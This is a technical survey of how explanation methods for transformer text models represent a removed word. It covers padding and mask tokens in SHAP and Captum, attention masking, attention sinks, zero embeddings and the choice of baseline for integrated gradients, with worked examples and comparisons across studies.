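One line of code can determine whether the model processes padding or ignores it. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* pads every text to 128 tokens and builds an attention mask that hides every token with ID 0, which is [PAD] in BERT. If a user of this code chose [PAD] as the replacement for removed words, the same line would hide those replacements too, resulting in attention masking. An older SHAP example pads reviews to 500 tokens and passes no attention mask, so the model processes hundreds of padding tokens after a short review, even before anyone removes a word. An explanation from this code describes how the classifier behaves with visible padding, which may differ from its behavior in normal use.

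### What SHAP and Captum insert by default

Many users don't choose a symbol and get their software's default. SHAP's text masker uses the tokenizer's mask token if there is one, so an explanation of a BERT classifier uses [MASK] unless the user changes the setting. The ferret library keeps this default because it passes only the tokenizer to SHAP's masker. When the masker returns a string, BERT's tokenizer converts the characters "[MASK]" back into the special token, but a model with a different tokenizer would process them as ordinary brackets and capital letters.

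If the tokenizer has no mask token, SHAP writes three dots instead. For generative models, one version of the SHAP code automatically uses the dots and merges neighbouring gaps, so a run of removed tokens leaves a single "...". If only "acting" and "superb" remain, the model gets "... acting ... superb ...", with three gaps where seven words used to be. Merging can therefore change the positions of the remaining words, and preserving those positions was the main advantage of a special token over deletion. The dots also carry meaning as ordinary punctuation. "The acting is ... but the plot is thin" could suggest that the reviewer is hesitating to criticize the acting.

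Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, has two adapters for attributing the output of generative models to parts of the prompt. According to Captum's *Utilities*, the adapter for single tokens inserts token number 0 by default, "which is commonly used for unknown token". Captum uses this adapter in its tutorial for Llama 2, where number 0 is indeed the unknown token. In other models it is something else:

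| Model | Token number 0 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | The unknown token |
| BERT | The padding token |
| RoBERTa | The token that starts a text |
| GPT-2 | An exclamation mark |

With GPT-2 and Captum's default setting, removing "superb" produces "The acting is! but the plot is thin". Captum's code for generative models fills the attention mask with ones, so the model always processes the inserted token, even if it is padding. A user can avoid the unexpected "!" by specifying the replacement as a token or a number.

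Captum's other adapter takes a template, such as "{} feels {} right now", and the words that fill its slots. By default, it replaces a removed word with an empty string but keeps the template's spaces. Removing the word in the second slot therefore leaves two spaces in a row, which many tokenizers handle differently from one. The user can instead supply a replacement for each slot, and the documentation's example replaces "depressed" with "neutral".

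Inseq, a library for explaining generated text, used the unknown token as its "no-information" baseline when a GitHub proposal suggested letting users choose another. In a model with a byte-based vocabulary, the unknown token is either a symbol that never occurs in ordinary text or one that marks the end of a text.

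## Hiding the word from attention

A hidden padding token can't affect the other positions, so one can just as well leave "superb" in place and hide it directly. Attention masking keeps the text, the tokens and their positions the same, but stops every other position from attending to position 4.

This method requires access to the model's attention mask, which an online service that only accepts text doesn't provide. But the tokenizer runs only once, on the original text, so no neighbouring word gets split differently. The altered inputs also all have the same length, so they are easy to run in one batch.

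### What the mask does to the weights

The mask adds a number m(j) to every score for token j. The number is 0 for a visible token and minus infinity for a hidden one:

weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) + m(j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) + m(k))

Since exp(−∞) is zero, the hidden token drops out of the sum in the denominator.

Suppose a position can attend to three tokens, "superb", "but" and "thin", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we hide "superb", the sum falls to 3.72 and the weights become 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The weights of "but" and "thin" have both tripled, the same rescaling as after a deletion, so "but" still gets 2.72 times as much weight as "thin".

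A score of zero would not hide the word. Since exp(0) is 1, "superb" would keep a weight of 0.21.

### Deletion with the old position numbers

If we hide a token in every layer, the remaining positions compute exactly what they would if we deleted it and kept their old position numbers. In the example sentence, hiding "superb" from all other positions in all twelve layers of BERT has the same effect on them as deleting it, provided that we still give "but" the vector for position 5, "the" the vector for position 6, and so on.

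The input vectors at the remaining positions are the same in both runs. In the first attention layer, these positions therefore have the same queries, keys and values, and each takes a weighted sum over the same visible tokens. The rest of the layer processes each position separately, including the residual connection, which adds a position's previous vector to its new one. So the remaining positions leave the first layer with the same vectors in both runs, and the same holds for every later layer. The final vector at [CLS] and the probability of "positive" are therefore also the same. In the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability*, Hase and colleagues likewise say that the difference between their attention mask and deletion is that the mask leaves the position embeddings unchanged.

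The model still computes a vector for "superb" at position 4 in every layer, so the equivalence holds only if the output doesn't depend on that vector. An ordinary BERT classifier meets this condition because it uses only the vector at [CLS]. A classifier that averages the final vectors of all positions must leave position 4 out of the average.

A decoder-only model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, and the residual connection carries the last token's own embedding into that vector even when the attention mask hides the token. Masking the question mark in "Is this the Krusty Krab?" therefore doesn't remove it, unless the prediction is taken from the token before it.

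The equivalence also means that attention masking shares a weakness of deletion. If we hide "not" in "The film is not good", the classifier processes "The film is good" with one position number missing, and will probably be confident that the review is positive.

### A missing position number

After we hide "superb", the visible tokens have position numbers 0 to 3 and 5 to 10. BERT's training texts used each of these positions many times, but never with gaps in the numbering. A test of sufficiency leaves a larger gap. If only "acting" and "superb" stay visible, they are at positions 2 and 4, and the closing [SEP] is at position 10. Even if we hide all nine words, [SEP] stays at 10, so the classifier still has some information about the length of the review.

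In models that encode relative distances, hiding "superb" leaves "is" and "but" two places apart, so no visible token is directly before "but". This affects an attention head (one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel) that has learned to attend to the preceding token. Suppose that, at "but", such a head gives "superb" a weight of 0.98 and two other tokens 0.01 each. Hiding "superb" raises the other two to 0.50 each. Deletion would instead put "is" directly before "but", and a mask token would put [MASK] there.

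With relative distances, hiding the first or last token of the input leaves no gap, because the distances between the other tokens stay the same. The result is exactly the same as deleting the token. Hiding and deleting also give the same result when software numbers positions by counting only the visible tokens, as some text-generation code does to handle padding at the start of a prompt. Someone who wants to keep the original numbers should therefore check how the software assigns them.

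The gap seems to do little harm to ordinary classifiers. When Hase and colleagues compared five options, attention masking and the mask token lowered accuracy the least.

### How a hidden word leaks through its neighbours

Hiding the word in only some layers does not remove it. Suppose "superb" is visible in the first layer and "but" gives it a weight of 0.30 there. The vector at "but" then contains 0.30 times the value vector of "superb". If we hide "superb" from the second layer on, [CLS] can no longer attend to its position, but it can still get some of the information about "superb" by attending to "but".

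How much leaks depends on how strongly each layer mixes information between positions. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured this by comparing how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions with how much comes from the position itself. The share from other positions was well below one half. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that what a position keeps from the previous layer already contains information from its context, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that little leaks. Small amounts can also add up across layers. If each of twelve layers replaced a fifth of every vector with context, only about 7% of the original vector would survive directly to the end.

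With generative models, it is easy to hide a word too late. To save time, software stores the keys and values of the prompt and reuses them for each new token. If someone hides a word only after the model has processed the prompt, the stored vectors of all later tokens in the prompt still contain information about it, so the mask has to be in place from the start.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed tokens in three ways (deletion, the mask token and attention masking) to check whether explanations give the right sign to a token's effect. Some of their models were recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. A recurrent network processes words one after another, so its representation of "but" already contains information about "superb" before the attention layer. Setting the attention weight of "superb"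 to zero therefore removes only part of its influence, although Liu and colleagues say that removed tokens no longer pass through the network. They also average their results over the three methods, which hides any differences between them.

### The first token of a generative model

Many generative models give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium and observed the same behaviour in Llama and DeepSeek models.

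*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that softmax forces attention to go somewhere even when no token matches the query, and an early token that every position can see is a convenient place. The first token is especially suitable in a decoder-only model, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that all later tokens can therefore attend to the first one, which receives no information from any other token.

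*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the sink mostly stores surplus attention and may add little to the weighted sum of values. In the same paper, models of up to one billion parameters developed no sinks when trained with a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to one.

A head with 95% of its attention on the sink may therefore be almost inactive. If we hide the sink, the weights of the other tokens grow twentyfold, and the head passes on a full-strength mixture of their values. The model's output can then change a great deal, and the sink token would get a high attribution score even if it meant nothing.

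*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) shows that the damage depends on training. Many models put a special start token before every text. When the researchers trained a model with this token always first and then left it out, the sink disappeared and performance fell sharply. In models trained without a fixed start token, a slightly weaker sink formed at whichever token came first.

If a model uses relative distances and has no fixed start token, hiding the first token before the model processes the text is the same as deleting it, so the next visible token can probably take over as the sink. This no longer works if the model has already processed the text with the first token visible. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a related failure in software that saves memory by storing only the most recent tokens. Perplexity,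 a measure of how badly the model predicts text, jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out. Keeping four initial tokens in memory restores normal performance.

The start token is not part of the user's text, so there is no reason to hide it in an explanation, and leaving it visible avoids most of the problem. Without a start token, a high score for the first word is suspect. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists several methods that influence a model's behaviour just by changing how much attention the first token receives or what information it carries.

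The first token in a decoder-only model can attend only to itself, so if the mask hides it from itself too, its softmax divides zero by zero. Letting a hidden token attend to itself prevents this and does not affect the other tokens.

Sinks are less of a concern in some other models. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* reports that hiding the main sinks causes only minor losses in masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masks over several rounds and can attend in both directions. Some newer decoder-only models have less need for a sink because they have a gate that lets a head output nothing.

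### Layers without pairwise weights

Some recent models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent or linear-attention layers, which need less computation on long texts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* examines a design with three such layers for every layer of full attention. In its simplest form, a linear-attention layer keeps a running sum S, to which each token adds the product of its key and value:

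S(i) = S(i − 1) + k(i) v(i)ᵀ

output(i) = q(i) S(i)

The layer doesn't compute a separate weight for each pair of positions, so the usual mask has no weights to act on. If the software applies the mask only in the full-attention layers, "superb" still enters the running sum and reaches every later position.

One can instead skip the update for "superb" by setting S(4) equal to S(3). This removes the word for all later positions, as deletion would, but may require custom code. *ZeroS* (2026) presents a linear-attention layer that is also computed with running sums, but its weights add up to zero instead of one, so the rule for rescaling the remaining weights doesn't apply.

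### Turning attention down

Between full visibility and complete hiding, one can also reduce a token's influence by degrees. Hase and colleagues give each token a mask value z(j), multiply the ordinary attention weights by these values, and rescale the results to add up to one:

new weight(i, j) = z(j) · weight(i, j) / Σₖ z(k) · weight(i, k)

With z = 0 for "superb" and 1 for the others, the weights are again 0, 0.73 and 0.27. This version's advantage is its gradient, which estimates how the prediction would change if a token became slightly more or less visible. Two of their methods for finding rationales use the gradient to choose which tokens to try next, but each token in the inputs they test is still either fully visible or fully hidden.

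*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name for explaining generative models. It multiplies all the attention scores for a token by 1 − f before the softmax, in every head and layer, and leaves the value vectors unchanged. The researchers set f to 0.9 and measure how much the loss on the target text rises. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with the target "fries", the loss rose most when they suppressed "burgers".

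AtMan's multiplication moves scores towards zero, which can increase attention to a token that it is supposed to suppress. In our example, multiplying by 0.1 lowers the score of "superb" from 2 to 0.2 and its weight from 0.67 to 0.25. The same multiplication has no effect on the score of "thin", which is already 0. If "superb" had started with a score of −2, its score would have risen to −0.2 and its weight from 0.04 to 0.18.

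Deiseroth and colleagues note that a score of zero doesn't remove a token. They also tried adding the logarithm of a factor to the score, which always lowers the weight and is mathematically the same as the graded mask of Hase and colleagues. This worked slightly better when they suppressed one token at a time, but slightly worse when they also suppressed tokens with similar embeddings, which their final method does to handle repeated information.

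The AtMan paper found that complete masking always did worse than partial suppression. This test used images, where neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object, so hiding one patch removes little. The result may not carry over to words. On questions about text passages, 73.7% of AtMan's total score fell on the annotated answers, compared with 72.7% for the best gradient-based method. This shows that AtMan can find the answer in a passage, but not that its scores match what the model would do without a given word.

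AtMan's scores become less reliable in long prompts. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hid a password in a long irrelevant text and asked Llama 2 for it. Only the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question should have mattered. These parts made up 7.5% of a 1,000-token prompt and received about 20% of AtMan's total score. In a 4,000-token prompt, they made up 1.9% and received 4.3%. Very small scores for thousands of irrelevant tokens can add up to most of the total.

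Zhang and colleagues propose learning a number to add to each token's attention scores, chosen to make the target answer more likely. Their method put 42% of the total on the relevant parts of the shorter prompt and 19% on those of the longer one. But it measures which tokens would help the answer if they got more attention, not what happens when a word is absent.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced Value Zeroing, which sets the token's value vector to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged. In the example, "superb" keeps its weight of 0.67 but contributes nothing, while "but" and "thin" still contribute with weights of 0.24 and 0.09. The sum points in the same direction as after attention masking, but is only a third as long. Value Zeroing should do less damage to a sink than masking does, because the sink still absorbs surplus attention.

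The table shows the effect of each intervention on "superb" in the three-token example.

| Intervention | Weights of "superb", "but" and "thin" | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | Everything |
| Attention masking | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | The position numbers of the other tokens |
| Graded mask of Hase and colleagues, z = 0.1 | 0.17, 0.61, 0.22 | The value vector and a reduced weight |
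| AtMan, f = 0.9 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.20 | The value vector and a weight that depends on the original score |
| Value Zeroing | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | All the weights, but the value vector of "superb" is zero |

Value Zeroing acts in one layer at a time, so information from earlier layers remains in the neighbouring vectors. It is designed this way to measure how much one position takes from another in that layer. The score is the cosine distance between a position's output vectors with and without the intervention, which compares their directions. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) used these scores to trace, layer by layer, which words in a sentence shape the model's vector for a target word.

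*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* combined the scores from all layers into one score per token for the whole model. It then compared these scores with how much the probability of the correct word fell when a token was blanked out, using sentences where BERT had to choose between words such as "do" and "does". The rank correlation was 0.26 for the pretrained model and 0.31 after fine-tuning, higher than for any other method compared but still weak. The worked example replaced the blanked-out token with the unknown token, so the test also depends on how a removed token is represented.

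## Setting the word's embedding to zero

A zero embedding replaces the token's embedding with zeros before the first layer, whereas Value Zeroing blanks what a token passes on in one layer. The model then has no information about which word stood there, so nothing about "superb" can leak through its neighbours. Unlike attention masking, this method also properly removes the last token of a prompt. It requires access to the model's embeddings.

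A row of zeros looks like a natural way to write "nothing", but the position still exists and the model still computes with it.

### What is left in BERT

In BERT, setting the token embedding of "superb" to zero leaves the other two parts of the input sum:

input(4) = position embedding(4) + segment embedding

BERT never met such a vector in training, because every position held some token. Its next step is layer normalization:

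normalized = g · (input − mean) / standard deviation + b

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the vector's 768 numbers, and g and b are learned vectors. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every vector the same length before g and b are applied, however short it was. If the token embedding of "superb" is twice as long as the sum of the position and segment embeddings, and at right angles to it, then the full sum is √5, or about 2.2, times as long as the position and segment part alone. Setting the token embedding to zero therefore makes that part about 2.2 times larger after normalization than it was in the original input. The other words then attend to a full-sized vector that amounts to "position 4, first text".

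Setting the whole sum to zero doesn't remove the word from the computation either, because normalization then returns b, and the attention layer computes a key and a value from b as it would from any other vector.

### What a decoder computes from zeros

Models in the Llama family add no position embeddings. They encode distances by rotating the queries and keys, and they use a simpler normalization, called RMS normalization:

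normalized = g · x / √(mean of x² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. There is no b, so a zero vector stays zero. The query, key and value are also zero, because the model computes them by multiplication alone, and rotating a zero vector doesn't change it.

A token with a zero key gets a score of zero but still receives attention. In the three-token example, zeroing "superb" changes the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 0, 1 and 0, and the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. "Superb" still has a weight of 0.21 but adds nothing to the attention output, because its value is zero. The output points in the same direction as it does with attention masking, but is 79% as long.

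How much attention the zeroed word gets depends on the other words' scores. Its own score is zero, and many tokens may score lower. If "but" and "thin" both scored −3, the zeroed word would get 91% of the attention, and the head would pass on very little.

The zeroed position also attends to other tokens. Its query is zero, so all its attention scores are equal. If the text begins with a start token, position 4 gives a weight of 0.20 each to the start token, "The", "acting", "is" and itself. The first layer therefore fills the position with an equal mix of the tokens before it, which is a crude summary of "The acting is". The second layer normalizes this mix to the usual length, and later words can attend to it as they would to a word.

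The first token can attend only to itself, so if its embedding is zero, its vector stays zero in every layer of a model with no bias terms. If all the embeddings are zero, including that of any start token, the same happens at every position, and the model gives each item in its vocabulary the same probability (1 in 32,000 for Llama 2). An input of all zeros is therefore neutral in such a model, although a single zero among words is not.

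Bias terms, which are learned constants added after a multiplication, change some of this. A key bias adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. A value bias makes no difference either, because the attention weights add up to one, so every position receives the bias exactly once. A query bias does matter, because the zeroed position then no longer spreads its attention evenly. A key bias also matters in models that rotate their keys, such as Qwen-2.5, because its effect then varies with distance.

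A zero embedding is easy to confuse with the embedding of token number 0. For one of its attribution methods, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) replaced all token numbers with 0 and used the corresponding embeddings. In Llama 2, one of the models it used, this inserts the unknown token.

### Integrated gradients

Zero embeddings owe much of their popularity to integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information, and follows the straight line from one to the other. For each number x(k) in the input embeddings, the score is

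IG(k) = (x(k) − x′(k)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(k) dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). A token's score is the sum of the attributions for all the numbers in its embedding.

The gradients are averaged because the gradient at the input alone can miss an important feature. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x seems not to matter. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output.

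This agreement always holds, for any differentiable model:

sum of all scores = f(x) − f(x′)

In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they recommend checking that it is that close. The number of points need not grow with the number of tokens, whereas leave-one-out needs a model run for every token.

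Under the sum rule, the total that the tokens share depends on the baseline's output, f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the model's output for the text. However, one would expect a two-label classifier to give a text without information a probability of about 0.5. An output near zero makes more sense for the classifier's logit, the raw score that it converts into a probability, because a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

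They add that the baseline should contain no signal, like a black image, as well as produce a low output. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that a network gives "elephant" a score of zero, but if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

### Do unimportant words have short embeddings?

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding vector. They concede that, unlike a black image, it is not a valid input. But they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a word of no importance would, in the limit, have the zero vector.

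The paper illustrates the method on a convolutional network that classifies questions and on a recurrent translation system. The attributions look sensible. For example, the method attributes the prediction of a numerical answer to "how many", and the English "and" to the German "und". But these examples don't compare the zero embedding with any other baseline, and neither network is a transformer.

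The argument is reasonable for a network that multiplies the embeddings directly by its weights, such as a convolutional network, because a short vector then changes the result only a little. Even then, the argument holds only if something shortens the vectors. A word that never affects the training loss gets no gradient, so its embedding stays at its starting value unless training also uses something like weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

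In a fine-tuned BERT, the embeddings come mostly from pretraining. A comma may be irrelevant to sentiment, but it is useful for predicting the words around it, so there is no reason to expect pretraining to give it a short vector. Fine-tuning probably doesn't shorten the vector much.

Normalization is a more serious problem. In a Llama-type model, halving the embedding of "superb" doesn't change its direction, so the halved and full embeddings are practically identical after normalization (apart from the effect of ε). The first attention layer therefore gets almost the same input for both, and a shorter embedding can't indicate that the word is less important. The length does affect how much of the embedding remains in the residual connection after the layer adds its output.

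Normalization also makes the first layer's input change quickly near zero and hardly at all further along the line to the word's embedding. At the zero vector, the slope of RMS normalization is g/√ε, so with g = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, a small change in the embedding becomes a thousand times larger. Evenly spaced points along the line may therefore miss much of the change in output.

Zero embeddings can also make training unstable. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced some input embeddings during continued pretraining of Llama and Qwen models. They report that zero vectors often made the gradients explode, while the average embedding of the vocabulary did not. Their experiment wasn't about attribution, but steep normalization near zero would explain the result.

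The zero baseline remains common. *Noiser* (2025), which attributes the outputs of large language models, still describes all-zero embeddings as the baseline for integrated gradients.

### Halfway between a word and its baseline

Integrated gradients averages the model's gradients over inputs on the straight line from a baseline to the text's embeddings. BERT's embedding table contains about 30,000 vectors, and text can't produce any others. The midpoint between the baseline and "superb" is the average of their two vectors, which isn't the embedding of any word. All the words of a text move together, so at α = 0.5 all nine embeddings are halfway between the baseline and their original values.

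*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses [MASK] as the baseline for a model trained with masks, and describes zero embeddings and padding as out-of-distribution for autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right. Even with this baseline, training covers only the two ends of the line between the [MASK] embedding and the word's embedding, not the points in between.

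Some researchers therefore replace the straight line with a path that passes close to real words. Discretized Integrated Gradients, a method from 2021, moves from word to word through the vocabulary. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) object in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* that the earlier method's steps can be uneven and stray far from both ends. They mark evenly spaced points on the straight line and look for a real word near each. Both methods then adjust the chosen words' vectors so that every number moves steadily towards its target, so the points they finally use are again not quite words.

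### Mask against padding

Enguehard compared the mask token with padding as baselines for integrated gradients, using three models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller BERT) and three datasets of film reviews. He computed the scores with 50 points and measured comprehensiveness by masking the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. The table shows comprehensiveness first with the padding baseline, then with the mask baseline.

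| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.251 → 0.445 | 0.227 → 0.405 | 0.235 → 0.345 |
| IMDB | 0.186 → 0.534 | 0.169 → 0.441 | 0.117 → 0.302 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 → 0.341 | 0.151 → 0.354 | 0.201 → 0.307 |

The mask token did better in all nine cases, often by a wide margin. Sufficiency also improved in all nine, though only from 0.414 to 0.410 for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes.

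The same experiments cast doubt on the bent path used by Discretized Integrated Gradients. With padding as the baseline, it had higher comprehensiveness than the straight line in all nine cases, but with the mask token it had lower comprehensiveness in all nine. Passing near real words seems to help when the baseline is poor and to hurt when it is better.

Sinha Roy and Kundu's improvement may also come more from the baseline than from the path. Their method uses the mask token and reached a comprehensiveness of 0.389 for DistilBERT on SST2, compared with 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients. Enguehard's result with padding was almost the same as 0.248, but his result with the mask token and a straight path was 0.445, higher than theirs.

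Enguehard's method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, moves one word at a time along the line from [MASK] and leaves the others unchanged. It was much less sensitive to the baseline, probably because at most one unfamiliar vector enters the text at a time. For BERT on SST2, comprehensiveness was 0.392 with the mask token and 0.393 with padding. The largest difference was for RoBERTa on IMDB, with 0.404 for the mask token and 0.291 for padding.

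By the sum rule, a word's total in this method, before a final rescaling, equals f(x) − f(x with that word masked), up to approximation error. This difference is the leave-one-out score with the mask token. Leave-one-out computes it with one extra model run per word, while Enguehard's main experiments used 50 gradient computations per word.

Sinha Roy and Kundu looked at the baselines' outputs directly. They gave a model texts consisting only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens:

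| Text made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Some values are above one, so they can't be probabilities. If they are logits, 0.07 corresponds to a probability of 0.52 and 1.12 to 0.75. In that case, 100 masks are close to neutral, while 100 padding tokens shift the prediction towards one label. For a single token, the mask is no more neutral than padding.

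Both papers prefer the mask token but give opposite reasons for distrusting padding. Enguehard says training leaves the padding embedding untouched, while Sinha Roy and Kundu suspect training has changed it. For models without a mask token, such as GPT, they suggest the zero vector or padding but report no test on such a model.

### Zero joins the comparison

Bastings and colleagues tested zero, mask and padding baselines by inserting artificial tokens that determined the label into part of the training data. BERT learned to rely on these tokens, with at least 99.7% accuracy on test texts that contained them, so a good attribution method should rank them highest. The test removes no words from the evaluated texts, which avoids favouring attribution methods that resemble the evaluation.

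The test covered nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Averaged over these, the share of shortcut tokens that integrated gradients put at the top was:

| Baseline | Explaining the logit | Explaining the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Zero vector | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Padding | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The averages in the right-hand column are for 1,000 points. The mask token's lead over zero almost disappears there, so the choice of output matters about as much as the choice of baseline. Each result comes from a single trained model. The length of the gradient at the input, which requires no baseline, scored 0.87 or more in every combination, far better than any of these.

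Padding and zero gave different results for BERT. BERT's padding embedding therefore can't be a row of zeros, as Enguehard describes it.

The zero baseline also gave odd results for BERT. They were the same with 100 points as with 1,000, and the same for logits as for probabilities. They all matched the results of a simpler method, which multiplies the gradient at the input by the embedding and follows no path. BERT is far from linear, so one would expect the path to matter.

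Normalization may explain this. If the path shrinks the whole vector at each position, including the position and segment parts, layer normalization restores the length, and BERT computes the same output at practically every point until the vector reaches zero. Averaging along the path would then only rescale the scores, and nearly all of the change from f(x′) to f(x) would happen in a stretch too short for the sum to cover. Checking the scores against the sum rule would reveal the problem.

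### A study that prefers zero

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They explained BERTAgent, a model based on RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The rating can be positive or negative. They compared zero, the mask token, padding and the mean of all vocabulary embeddings as baselines, using 4,735 tweets and sentences from four datasets. The special tokens at the start and end kept their own embeddings.

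The choice of baseline made little difference to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The mask token was consistently the worst, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equal. The zero baseline's output was closest to zero at almost all lengths. The mask token's output hardly varied with length but was further from zero. The outputs for padding and the mean were further still at most lengths, and the mean's were the highest.

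The mask token came first in only one test, the integration error:

error = |sum of scores − (f(x) − f(x′))| / |f(x) − f(x′)|

Setting the embedding to zero came a close second, and padding and the mean were clearly worse. The researchers chose zero with 300 points because it was among the best in every test.

A small integration error shows that the sum approximates the integral well, not that the baseline represents an absent word. The model's output may simply change more smoothly along the line from [MASK] than along the line from zero, where normalization is steep. The error is also divided by the difference between f(x) and f(x′). If the sum is off by 0.02, the error is 5% when they differ by 0.40, but 40% when they differ by 0.05. A baseline therefore looks worse if its output happens to be close to the text's.

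### Why the results conflict

Enguehard didn't test a zero baseline, so his results directly contradict those of Aghababaei and colleagues only on mask versus padding. He found that the mask token had a large advantage over padding, while they found that it had a small disadvantage.

The type of model can't be the whole reason, since both studies include RoBERTa. The number of points is unlikely to be the reason either. When Enguehard raised it from 50 to 250 for BERT with the mask baseline, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352, and Aghababaei and colleagues also saw almost no effect above 50.

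The two studies measured different things. Enguehard's classifiers label text as positive or negative, and his comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted label's probability. Aghababaei and colleagues rank tokens by the absolute value of their scores and count any change in the output, up or down. In "The acting is superb but the plot is thin", their ranking could put "thin" near the top for a positive rating because it strongly opposes that rating.

 

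The most likely cause is that fine-tuning doesn't teach a model what to output for a text made up of masks, zeros or padding. The output then depends partly on chance details of training, as with the lone mask in the dictionary example. So one fine-tuned model may be nearly neutral on masks and another on zeros. The mask token was close to neutral in Sinha Roy and Kundu's model, and zero was closer in BERTAgent.

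If so, the number of models matters more than the number of texts. Aghababaei and colleagues used thousands of texts but only one model, so we can't use their significance test to predict results for another. Enguehard's nine combinations of model and dataset are better evidence that the mask token usually beats padding for BERT-type sentiment classifiers. The evidence is weaker for choosing between the mask token and zero. Bastings and colleagues found a clear advantage for the mask token on logits and almost none on probabilities, and BERTAgent favours zero. It takes little computation to run a particular model on each candidate baseline at several lengths and check the sum rule.

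### Average and learned vectors

The mean embedding avoids the steep region around zero, and its length is probably closer to that of a word. But averaging over the vocabulary gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the", and the result is still not a vector that the model has processed in a text. In BERTAgent, the mean embedding worked as well as the zero embedding when the researchers removed words, but the model's output for it was the least neutral.

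One can also learn the replacement. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that multiplying an embedding by zero assumes that the zero vector carries no information. They replace it with a learned vector b:

new x(i) = z(i) · x(i) + (1 − z(i)) · b

A small network chooses z(i) for each token, and a value of 0 hides the token completely. The network and b are trained together to hide as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. On a BERT sentiment classifier, hiding 46.3% of the input tokens changed the F1 score from 37.9% to 38.3%.

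The vector b is therefore good at leaving predictions unchanged, but it isn't necessarily neutral, because training rewards any b that lets the network hide more tokens, even one that influences the model in a helpful way. All texts share the same b, so it can't encode the answer to each of them, but it may still suit common cases better than rare ones. De Cao and colleagues also speculate that integrated gradients showed no clear pattern in their question-answering example because the method used a zero baseline.

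### Shrinking an embedding part of the way

Some evaluation scores for rationales set parts of embeddings to zero. An embedding can also be shrunk without reaching zero. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained a network that multiplies each token's embedding by a number between 0 and 1. They tested it on a transformer that classifies DNA sequences, with six letters of DNA per token. They argue that scaling reduces a token's influence but preserves its meaning, because the vector keeps its direction. In a model that normalizes its inputs, however, shrinking a vector to a quarter of its length can leave the input to the first attention layer much the same.

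Their results suggest that shrunken tokens still carry much information. With the graded values, the classifier identified the superkingdom of a sequence with 98.39% balanced accuracy, compared with 99.05% on the full sequence. When they rounded the values to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 76.42%. Rounding also reduced accuracy for the genus, from 69.88% to 40.86%. Tokens with values below one half evidently contributed to the classification. For this reason, De Cao and colleagues count any value above zero as a leak.

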